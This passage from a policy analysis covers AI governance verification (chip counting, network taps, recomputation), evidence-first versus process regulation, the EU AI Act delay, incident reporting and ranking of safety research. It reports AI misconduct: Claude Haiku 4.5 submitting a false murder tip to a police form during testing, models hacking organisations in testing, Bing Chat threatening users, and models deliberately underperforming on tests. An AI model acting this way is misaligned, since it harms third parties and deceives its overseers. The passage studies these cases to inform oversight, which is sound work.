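| Copying network traffic | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Taps that send out only hashes | Research designs, with no commercial product that Cankaya knows of |
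| Removing hidden signals from traffic | Prototype on a programmable switch, but not yet in the simpler hardware a treaty would need |
| Exact recomputation | Demonstrated for inference on a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Holding back output until a second device has checked it | Small prototype with one trusted device, without rival parties |
| Filling a machine's memory to show that it hides nothing | First experiments |
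| AI software that inspects records | Demonstration that judged from sensor data whether chips were training |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the taps in more detail, but engineers still have to validate the design and test it against attacks. In *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction for general readers, Cankaya says that many pieces need extensive work.

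### How many checks are enough?

Recomputing everything would require about as much computing as the original work. Checking randomly chosen segments of the work requires far less. If 1% of segments break the rules, and checking a segment always reveals any violation in it, the chance that 300 checks find at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%. If only 0.1% break the rules, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total amount of work, so at a site that processes millions of segments a day, 300 is a negligible share.

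Even a 1% violation can matter, because a site that could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days could use 1% of its computing to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in the same period. The parties therefore have to base the number of checks on the smallest violation they want to catch. If each check recognised a violation only half the time, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300.

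False alarms are harder to deal with. Suppose one honest segment in 1,000 fails to reproduce because of a fault. Then 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a cheat who is caught can blame the equipment. More checks would help distinguish faults from cheating. In 3,000 checks, faults at that rate would cause about three failures, while violations in 1% of the work would cause about 30. Cankaya recommends that the parties agree beforehand how an investigation will proceed and how much each side must disclose at each stage.

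Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical than they are for a full training run. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips serving a 13-billion-parameter model. One chip takes 803 seconds to prove one response, so 100 chips could prove about 11,000 responses a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's inference broke the rules. Such proofs would remove the need for an auditing room, but current ones don't exactly reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips, and frontier models are much larger.

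### What inspectors can replace, and what they might learn

Inspectors could start work before any of this equipment is ready. MIRI's *Summary* describes visits, similar to inspections under the START nuclear treaty, in which they would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access of this kind can often replace missing technology.

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can see what the chips are computing. Without taps and a sealed auditing room, somebody would have to read the operator's code, data or logs, which could reveal trade secrets or military plans. States have refused inspections for such reasons before. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what they learnt about his security services against him.

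Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about an ordinary walk through a data centre, where a visitor would see the layout, machines and cables, but little else of value. This seems right for commercial sites, but a military might object even to revealing where its chips are, since an enemy could attack them. States could reduce the problem by keeping AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment. They might also build data centres in containers and move them to a secret place after inspection, with monitoring devices still attached.

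Inspectors can't examine millions of chips in detail every month. They could check each site thoroughly once and then recheck random samples, or machines that the operator has repaired.

None of this helps with an undeclared site. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of Cankaya's paper, one commenter objects that the scheme fails if a government can build data centres the other side doesn't know about. The reply accepts this and calls the problem more political than technical. The exception is large, because the million or so AI chips without a traceable owner could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month if one state controlled them all. It is unlikely that one state does, but a treaty would have to include tracking new chips from the factory and searching for old ones.

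### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can verify an agreement without trusting each other. Until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own satellites and intelligence. New ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible, and it added on-site inspections. US Secretary of State George Shultz, who supported the treaty, told the Senate that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

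The auditing room is the closest parallel to nuclear inspection. Nuclear researchers built devices that analyse a warhead's radiation but show inspectors only whether the warhead passed, because the full measurement could reveal its design. Cankaya's system follows the same principle. AI chips, like nuclear material, can be made by very few producers, so authorities can count them near where they are made.

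Unlike uranium, which keeps physical evidence of how far it has been enriched, a chip doesn't show whether it trained a forbidden model yesterday or answered customers' questions. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing, as it would be if someone stole a warhead. The compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, while the amount of material needed for a bomb does not, so a treaty with a fixed compute limit would become weaker even if everyone obeyed it.

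History also gives reasons to doubt that states would agree to a limit. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without formal verification, partly because the great powers thought secret violations would not seriously threaten them. Governments are unlikely to think the same about AI. Harack and colleagues acknowledge a pessimistic reading of the record, in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Better verification would remove one obstacle to restraint, but a government that expects to win an AI race may still prefer to continue development.

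In these ratings, the hostile party is a state that has signed the agreement and is trying to cheat in secret.

| Assumption | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count the chips at declared sites | Replaceable by reliable remote location checks | Currently deployable | Currently deployable, if the state admits them |
| No state has a large hidden cluster | Necessary | Near-term, through records of chip sales | Requires R&D |
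| Taps capture everything that enters and leaves a site | Replaceable by evidence from chips | Near-term | Requires R&D |
| Recomputation can confirm declared work | Necessary if the treaty allows some large-scale computing and bans other kinds | Near-term for inference, requires R&D for frontier training | Requires R&D |
| An audit reveals nothing except its result | Necessary between rivals | Near-term | Requires R&D |
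| States can trust one another's model tests | Necessary for a shared testing regime | Near-term for confirming which model testers used | Requires R&D |
| Insiders will report violations | Helpful | Currently deployable | Currently deployable, but nobody knows how well it works |
| States can verify detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons | Necessary if the treaty covers them | Requires R&D | Speculative |

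Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027. By then, states could have cameras at declared sites and inspectors counting chips, but recomputation between rivals would probably still be in trials.

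## Should laws wait until their technical basis is ready?

Many of the techniques described so far are unfinished, but some laws that rely on them are already in force. Some people think legislators should have waited for better evidence. Others reply that companies hold much of that evidence and won't release it until a law requires it.

### The case for evidence first

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argues that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer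 systems.

One reason to wait is that a rule based on a poor measurement can restrict the wrong thing. A model's high score on written virology questions might have seemed a good reason to restrict it, until the laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. Weak rules can also give false assurance, for example when an authority licenses a model after a test that missed its dangerous abilities.

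Early rules may also favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply with a badly designed duty. The AI Act originally required every company that provided or used AI systems to ensure that its staff understood AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, found that this requirement didn't suit every company and was a particular burden on smaller ones. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding.

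Some supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to act in the meantime. By 2025, leading supporters were recommending more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. They also proposed "if-then" rules, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on such a response.

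### The case for rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies to the 2024 article and similar calls. It agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that setting the standard too high makes evidence harder to collect.

Part of their argument is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study some harms less because those harms are hard to measure in a laboratory.

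A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the calculation used earlier for capability tests.

Casper and his co-authors also describe how industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show whether the evidence for a particular AI risk is strong enough.

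Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. A badly chosen compute threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if it only determines who must register a model, but the mistake is much more serious if the threshold determines who may release one.

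Casper and his co-authors list 15 process rules, such as registering models, reporting on risks and documenting security. As of February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of them fully and five partly. The US had fully adopted only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI. Critics object that the rules are burdensome, but Casper and his co-authors answer that leading developers have already promised to do even the more demanding things on the list. Critics also worry that the information the rules produce will lead to stricter laws. The co-authors reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

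The reply on stricter laws is convincing, but process rules also depend on technical assumptions. The list includes labels for AI-generated content, which are easy to remove, and independent risk assessments, which can't yet rule out dangerous abilities. A compulsory assessment could create the same false assurance as a licence if the public mistakes a weak test for a strong one.

The two sides agree on much, including more disclosure and outside testing. They disagree mainly about whether to impose bans, caps and licences while the evidence is incomplete. The answer should depend partly on whether a mistake can be corrected. Waiting for evidence is riskier when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because published weights can't be recalled.

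### Writing a law around a missing technique

Legislators often act before a technique is ready and make some allowance for its weaknesses. One such allowance is a **feasibility clause**, which limits a duty to what is technically possible. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content, but the marking has to meet the article's four tests only as far as this is "technically feasible". The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes requires reliable checks for diverted chips "to the maximum extent practicable".

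Such clauses keep a law from requiring the impossible, but someone has to decide what is possible. The regulated companies usually know the most about this, but they have a reason to understate what they can do, as in the dispute over chip location checks. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a list of methods it considers feasible and requiring any company that disagrees to explain why.

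The date used to judge feasibility also matters. The chip bill refers to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, but the Commerce Department then has a year to impose the first requirement. That requirement wouldn't have to include a better method that appears during the year.

The EU's 2026 regulation has a more flexible test in its new ban on certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If such output is foreseeable and reproducible, the provider needs adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The duty therefore becomes stricter as safeguards improve, but companies are less certain about what they must do.

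Legislators can start with a rough threshold if officials can revise it later, as they can with the training compute threshold in the AI Act. This helps only if officials do revise it, and companies have less warning when the number can change quickly.

Codes of practice leave the technical details to experts, who can revise them more easily than a parliament can amend a law. But codes give companies less legal protection than harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and the 2026 regulation confirms that codes don't provide this presumption. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so companies that build frontier models have only the code to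 follow.

### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk rules?

Legislators can also delay a law they have already passed. The AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many that affect people's safety or access to jobs and credit. These requirements are separate from the rules for frontier models. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives the old and new dates for the high-risk requirements.

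| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Employment, education, law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation dates the Parliament's vote to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June, although the Parliament's timeline puts adoption in May. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original dates.

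Missing standards were a major cause of the delay. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In November the Commission proposed the postponement. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that the Commission's proposal tied the start of the rules to when standards became available, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. This is strong evidence that the standards mattered, because the Commission would have let the rules start earlier if the standards had been ready.

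Late standards weren't the only cause of the postponement. The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking compliance. Cooley calls the late standards the primary reason for postponing the rules for stand-alone systems, while the European Parliament's summary calls them one of the reasons. There was also political pressure. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the change was discussed in terms of simplification and competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gives the EU more time.

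The delay in standards alone would have made the original date difficult to meet. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still developing the rest. But even if they had finished on time, the authorities would still have been missing, so the EU might have postponed some of the rules anyway.

The postponement is weaker support for the idea that law should wait for science. The regulation attributes it to late documents and institutions, and doesn't mention an unsolved scientific problem. Some standards may be late partly because qualities such as robustness are hard to measure, but the regulation doesn't give that as a reason. Meanwhile, the duty to mark AI-generated content went ahead with only a short grace period, even though text watermarks are weak. The EU was willing to proceed with this much less mature technique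 because it had a voluntary code and a feasibility clause.

Delay also leaves people without the Act's safeguards for another 16 months, including job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects. The EU could have limited this harm by keeping the original date for simple duties, such as record-keeping, and postponing only those that needed standards. The final law also drops the link between the start date and the standards. This gives companies certainty, but the EU will face the same choice again if the standards aren't ready by December 2027.

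### Rules that need no new technique

Some process rules could work even if research on watermarks, chips and capability tests made no further progress. A law can require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess risks and what they will do about them. It can require companies to report serious incidents to an authority within a fixed time, and forbid them from punishing employees who report violations.

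These rules produce evidence that companies might otherwise suppress. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible defect in an email, an opposing lawyer could use it in court. If the law requires companies to document risks, they break it by leaving one out.

One company's disclosure can also prompt others to look for the same problem. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to begin the review that found the first three of its hacking incidents. Both disclosures would have been useful to a regulator, and neither required a new scientific method.

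### A false tip about a murder

A much less serious incident shows what these rules still depend on. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site gave no description.

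According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

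Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Of the 81-day delay, 72 days passed before anyone noticed the tip and nine more before the company told the police. If a law had required a report within three days of discovery, the police would have heard by day 75 instead of day 81.

The other two rules would not have helped much either. Employees couldn't have reported an incident that nobody knew about. A published framework might have revealed that the company wasn't checking these tests promptly, but only if it described the monitoring in detail. The police couldn't have reported the incident, since the tip was in their spam folder.

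A reporting law might not have covered the case. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. A law that covers only serious harm would miss such cases, even though they can give early warning of behaviour that could later do more damage. A law that covers every unintended action could overwhelm the authority with trivial reports. A reasonable compromise would be to require immediate reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of minor ones.

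Incidents are hard to find partly because there are so many records to search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search for hacking incidents relied on AI agents and missed a set of records that contained an incident from January. The company found those records in August because it was preparing material to share with METR, an outside organization. In the wider search that followed, Claude had to review 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access. Even a company that is trying to find incidents can therefore miss one for seven months.

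In the ratings below, the hostile party is a company that conceals incidents, except where the table mentions the model.

| Assumption | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can describe how they manage risk | Necessary for published frameworks | Currently deployable | Currently deployable, but the description may be misleading |
| Employees can safely report violations | Helpful | Currently deployable | Currently deployable, if employees know of the violation |
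| Companies will report the incidents they know about | Necessary for incident reports | Currently deployable | Near-term, if outsiders can inspect the records |
| Companies can find incidents in their own records | Necessary for complete reports | Near-term | Requires R&D if the model disguises its actions |

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason to search less, since they will then have less to report. The law should therefore require a minimum amount of searching. For actions on outside websites, much of this searching is ordinary engineering. A company could log every form its models submit and have someone review the log each week, which would probably have caught the false tip within days. It could also block submissions until the monitoring works. After the incident, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal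 evaluations.

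## Which research would make the most policies workable?

Reviewing a log every week takes staff and money but no research. Most of the other policies depend on solving at least one of eight harder technical problems. A funder with a limited budget could choose among these problems by counting how many policies depend on each.

How much a policy depends on a technique changes with the wording of the rule, so the comparison needs one version of each policy:

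- Thresholds: duties apply above a set amount of training compute, as in the EU.
- Test triggers: the results of capability tests decide which safeguards a model needs.
- Licensing: a developer has to wait for approval before releasing a model.
- Open weights: safeguards have to hold after publication.
- Marking: providers mark AI-generated content, as the EU requires.
- Chip tracking: exporters confirm where chips are, as under the Chip Security Act.
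- Chip limits: chips refuse unlicensed training runs above a set size.
- Treaty: rival states cap training runs but allow other large-scale computing.

### The dependency table

| Problem | Thresholds | Test triggers | Licensing | Open weights | Marking | Chip tracking | Chip limits | Treaty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid capability tests | helpful | necessary | necessary | necessary | none | none | none | helpful | 8 |
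| Compute accounting | necessary | replaceable | replaceable | helpful | none | none | necessary | necessary | 8 |
| Detection of undeclared compute | helpful | helpful | necessary | none | none | none | helpful | necessary | 7 |
| Proof of workloads | helpful | replaceable | replaceable | helpful | none | none | necessary | necessary | 7 |
| Durable safeguards for open weights | none | helpful | helpful | necessary | helpful | none | none | none | 5 |
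| Evidence that a system is safe enough | none | helpful | necessary | replaceable | none | none | none | helpful | 4.5 |
| Chip location | none | none | none | none | none | replaceable | helpful | replaceable | 2 |
| Robust content marking | none | none | none | none | necessary | none | none | none | 2 |

Compute accounting here means an agreed rule for what to count and a way to count it from accurate records. Proof of workloads means showing that the records are accurate.

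A necessary technique scores 2, a helpful one 1, a replaceable one 0.5, and an irrelevant one 0. Reading from left to right, the row for capability tests gives

1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 8,

and the row for compute accounting gives

2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8.

Accounting's three scores of 2 come from policies that state their limits in compute. It scores only 0.5 for test triggers and licensing because a legislature could instead use revenue to decide which developers those rules cover.

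These grades are judgements, and regrading one cell from necessary to helpful changes a total by a full point, so the difference between 8 and 7 means very little. The gap between 7 and 5 is slightly more reliable.

In every column, capability tests matter at least as much as evidence of safety, and accounting matters at least as much as proof of workloads, so these two comparisons hold however the policies are weighted. This makes sense because a safety case draws on test results, and nobody can prove that a run stayed under a limit without a rule for what counts towards it.

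The totals don't show that some policies need several solutions at once. Thresholds need only accounting, and test triggers need only valid tests. But chip limits need accounting and proof of workloads, a treaty needs both of those and detection, and licensing needs tests, detection and evidence of safety. If researchers solved the four highest-scoring problems, five of the eight policies would have everything they need, including chip tracking, which can already use inspections. The other three would each still need one more solution: durable safeguards for open-weight rules, evidence of safety for licensing, and robust marks for content marking.

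A different set of four advances would also make five policies workable, without any new hardware. The set consists of tests, accounting, durable safeguards and robust marking. It is less promising because fully robust watermarks are probably impossible.

### Discovery, engineering or a standard?

Some of these problems need a scientific discovery, and others mostly need people to agree on something and use it. The next table sorts them and gives each two factors. The tractability factor is 1 for work that is mostly standards or engineering, 0.5 for a mixture, and 0.25 for work that depends on discovery. The time factor is 1 if a solution could be in use within two years, 0.5 for two to five years, and 0.25 for longer.

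| Problem | What it mainly needs | Tractability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid capability tests | Engineering for trials and containment, discovery for models that underperform on purpose | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compute accounting | A standard | 1 | 1 |
| Detection of undeclared compute | Engineering, with research on concealed sites | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proof of workloads | Engineering and research, then years of manufacturing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
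| Durable safeguards for open weights | Discovery | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Evidence that a system is safe enough | Discovery | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chip location | Engineering and adoption | 1 | 1 |
| Robust content marking | Standards and adoption for files, with no known solution for text that someone rewrites | 0.5 | 1 |

For content marking, Casper and Mindermann say the largest barrier is standardisation and integration into applications, ahead of the need for better techniques. They also say that suitable methods for giving outside testers secure access are known but seldom used. They doubt that science is the main bottleneck in managing AI risk, because researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them. That is a good reason not to treat a ranking of research as a complete plan for spending on AI safety.

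### Does the ranking survive other weights?

The table below recalculates the scores in four ways. The stakes column counts licensing and the treaty three times; test triggers, open-weight rules and chip limits twice; and the rest once. The next two columns multiply the original score by the factors for tractability and time. The last column counts only thresholds, test triggers, marking and chip tracking, the four policies already in use or close to becoming law.

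| Problem | Original | Stakes | Tractability | Time | Current policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid capability tests | 8 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Compute accounting | 8 | 16.5 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Detection of undeclared compute | 7 | 17 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Proof of workloads | 7 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Durable safeguards for open weights | 5 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Evidence that a system is safe enough | 4.5 | 12 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
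| Chip location | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Robust content marking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Capability tests rank first or second in every column, and accounting never ranks below third. Proof of workloads ranks much less consistently. It drops to seventh in the column that accounts for time, because new chips take so long to replace old ones. If retrofitted equipment could prove workloads in two to five years, its score in that column would double to 3.5, equal to detection's.

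Giving a low score to slow research can also be a mistake. If a government expects to need proof of workloads in 2034, the long lead time is a reason to start now. Ansari makes this argument about on-chip methods, which depend on chipmaking staying concentrated.

The ranking depends most on how much weight a treaty gets. If the treaty counts three times as much as each of the other policies, accounting scores 12, detection and proof of workloads score 11 each, and capability tests fall to fourth with 10. If the treaty gets no weight because no rival would sign it, capability tests rank first with 7, accounting scores 6, and durable safeguards tie with detection and proof of workloads at 5. Someone who thinks that only an international limit can prevent a disaster should therefore fund research on a different set of problems from someone who expects to rely on domestic law.

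### How other researchers set priorities

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the broadest recent list of research priorities. Casper and Mindermann arrange the priorities under seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control. In six of them, the priorities include some form of better testing before release. For the seventh, child safety, they ask for better measurement of real-world harm. They also say better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. This emphasis on testing agrees well with the high score for tests.

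The agreement is weaker elsewhere. The Consensus calls for safeguards that survive modification, which are fifth in the original ranking here, in three of its seven areas. Hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping commitments is one of five themes that recur across all the areas. The Consensus doesn't call for compute accounting in any area, probably because it starts from harms and a poor accounting rule doesn't hurt anyone directly. It does not rank its priorities, and its contributors disagree about how to rank them.

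Ansari's four priorities for hardware research are on-chip compute metering, proof-of-training protocols, sealed processors that produce verifiable claims, and hardware licences. All four are forms of proof of workloads or ways to enforce it. Ansari chose them because together they could support a verifiable treaty, and found that domestic regulation can mostly work with existing tools. Ansari's list is therefore close to the ranking that results from giving the treaty most of the weight.

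A second list in the same paper keeps metering and proof of training but replaces the other two items with ways to govern inference, which researchers have barely studied, and the design of institutions through which governments could share control of chips. The unsolved problems may therefore include voting rules as well as circuit design. Ansari wants governments to fund this research now rather than pass laws that assume it has already succeeded.

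Cankaya agrees about the goal but would spend the money on network taps and recomputation that engineers could add to existing data centres. That seems the better first investment for anyone who wants a treaty before the mid-2030s, although the retrofitted design still doesn't cover large training runs well.

Reuel and colleagues list problems without ranking them. Their list covers nearly everything in the dependency table and some problems that the table omits, such as access to training data and the environmental impact of AI. For a funder, the most useful part may be a guide that sorts the problems by the training a researcher needs. For example, checking a chip's location appears under cryptography and hardware engineering, so a programme that recruits only machine-learning researchers would miss many of the people it needs.

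*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks research areas using ratings from 53 experts. The experts rated areas from 1 to 5 on whether solving the problem would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. An area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings.

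Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about testing for dangerous capabilities. The experts rated tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, which multiply to a score of about 20.2. They rated confidential computing, which underlies much of the work on attestation, almost as important (4.57) but less tractable (3.43), for a score of about 15.7. O'Brien and Dolan's team recommends larger programmes over two to five years for such security work.

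The survey supports putting tests near the top, and its respondents were more hopeful about them than the tractability factor of 0.5 used above implies. With a factor of 1, tests would tie with accounting in that column too. But the evidence is thin, because only about one in ten of the invited researchers took part and just three people rated the importance of the weapons tests. The score for a related area, finding hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance, is a better guide because it is based on 16 ratings, and it was still 18.6. The team also recruited many respondents because they had published on the areas they were rating, and because the answers are anonymous, nobody can check whether people favoured their own work.

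### Where the money goes

The largest grant went to research that most closely matches "evidence of safety", which is sixth in the original ranking. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on hiring and on how much compute the work needs.

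Other alignment and safety research also has substantial support. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that the research group obtained in 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

Research on verification hardware gets much less funding. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered $2 million to $10 million in total for location checks, chip licences, tamper-resistant enclosures and attempts to break them. That is at most one-sixteenth of Resolution's grant. The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on topics ranging from zero-knowledge proofs to analog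 sensors.

Some money for related techniques comes from people with commercial problems. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes a 15-person start-up that raised $13 million in November to sell hardware-backed evidence of where a model runs. The start-up's potential customers include companies that have promised to keep data inside a region.

The British research agency ARIA is also funding cryptographic checks between AI agents that act for different owners, offering £100,000 to £3 million per team (*Scaling Trust call for proposals*, 2026). In *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, Kleppmann (2026) gives the example of a supplier proving that it made a component as it claims. The centre has £2.4 million to study such proofs. Its work could help prove what workloads a data centre has run, but a rival state's data centre is a much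 harder case than a supplier's factory.

Better alignment would make AI safer even if no government passed another law, and the dependency table counts only help to policies, so these sums don't show that alignment research gets too much money. The comparison is more useful for finding gaps that would cost little to fill. None of the programmes above is specifically for compute accounting, where a standards body with a few specialists could probably do most of the work. Capability tests are also inexpensive by comparison. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each, the price of the 2025 laboratory trial, would cost $3.8 million, or about 2.4% of Resolution's grant. A funder with a few million dollars could do a lot of good in either area. The case for charitable funding of chip location is weaker, since Nvidia and private investors are already paying for it.

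### Does counting policies reward the wrong problems?

The ranking gives all eight policies equal weight, although they are not equally important. A technique that slightly improved five minor rules would score 5, while one that made a single vital rule possible would score 2. The ranking also depends on which policies get their own column. Splitting the treaty into separate agreements on training and inference would raise the score of every problem the treaty depends on, even though nothing else had changed.

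Weighting policies by their stakes answers part of this objection, but the weights depend on a judgement about which harms matter. Durable safeguards never overtake capability tests, however heavily open-weight rules count, because those rules need the tests just as much. A regulator has to know whether a model is dangerous before deciding whether it needs durable safeguards. The objection is much stronger for detection and proof of workloads, whose rank depends on the importance of a treaty, and strongest for content marking, which only one policy needs. A government that worries most about faked recordings should fund marking whatever its total.

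### Research that can backfire

Some of this research could also speed up AI development or make surveillance easier. One surveyed expert worried that research on predicting new capabilities would help developers build them, and suggested giving independent and academic researchers access to the most advanced models. Harder capability tests carry a similar risk because developers can use good benchmarks as training targets.

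Casper and Mindermann warn of "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that doesn't make AI safer on balance. Their example is research on overseeing very capable systems, which may help people control those systems but may also encourage companies to build models that people can't reliably monitor. This is a serious concern for evidence of safety, because a company needs a persuasive safety case before it releases a more capable system.

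The surveillance problem mainly affects detection and proof of workloads. Funders can reduce it by giving priority to designs that reveal as little as possible, as Longview Philanthropy does. One example is a check that identifies a chip's country but not its exact location. For the same reason, some of the surveyed experts wanted monitoring of AI agents to stay outside direct government control. Neither measure removes the risk, because a later government can change how it uses a tool. Another advantage of compute accounting is that it has the fewest problems of this kind, since a rule for adding up a developer's own records helps nobody train a better model or watch its users.

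### Could AI systems do the research sooner?

AI could greatly shorten some of these timelines, mainly those for problems that people can solve on a computer. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* argues that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can check it. ARIA wants AI to help prove mathematically that software and hardware behave as specified. Its *Funding opportunities* page lists a separate £20 million call that will test this approach in cybersecurity. If it works, engineers could prove the software in a network tap or a guarantee processor correct much sooner.

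Resolution takes a similar approach to alignment. It expects theory to make automated research more useful, because a proof is a better way to identify promising ideas than a large number of experiments. Both are still research programmes with ambitious goals, so they are weak evidence about how much time AI will save.

AI saves less time when a project also has to wait for factories or people. Suppose on-chip verification takes 4 years to develop and another 4 to spread through data centres. If AI made development four times faster, the total would fall from 8 years to 5. If development took only 18 months to begin with, the total would fall from 5.5 years to about 4.4. Even instant research would leave the 4 years of deployment. AI could help researchers prepare a laboratory trial and analyse the results, but novices would still need their eight weeks at the bench. It could also produce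 a good draft of an accounting standard in a day, but a committee might then take a year to review it.

Evidence of safety is limited in a different way, because people need a reason to trust the results if AI systems do much of the research. Casper and Mindermann note that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that now oversee others. A simple program can check a formal proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, but an argument about how a model will behave in the real world is much harder to check.

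Faster research also brings stronger models sooner and makes tests go out of date more quickly. The benefit depends on whether AI speeds up work on safeguards more than it speeds up everything else. This favours methods that need little manufacturing. Longview Philanthropy already prefers mechanisms that engineers can install through a firmware update or add to existing chips within one to five years. Among hardware projects, these are the ones where AI could save the largest share of the time.
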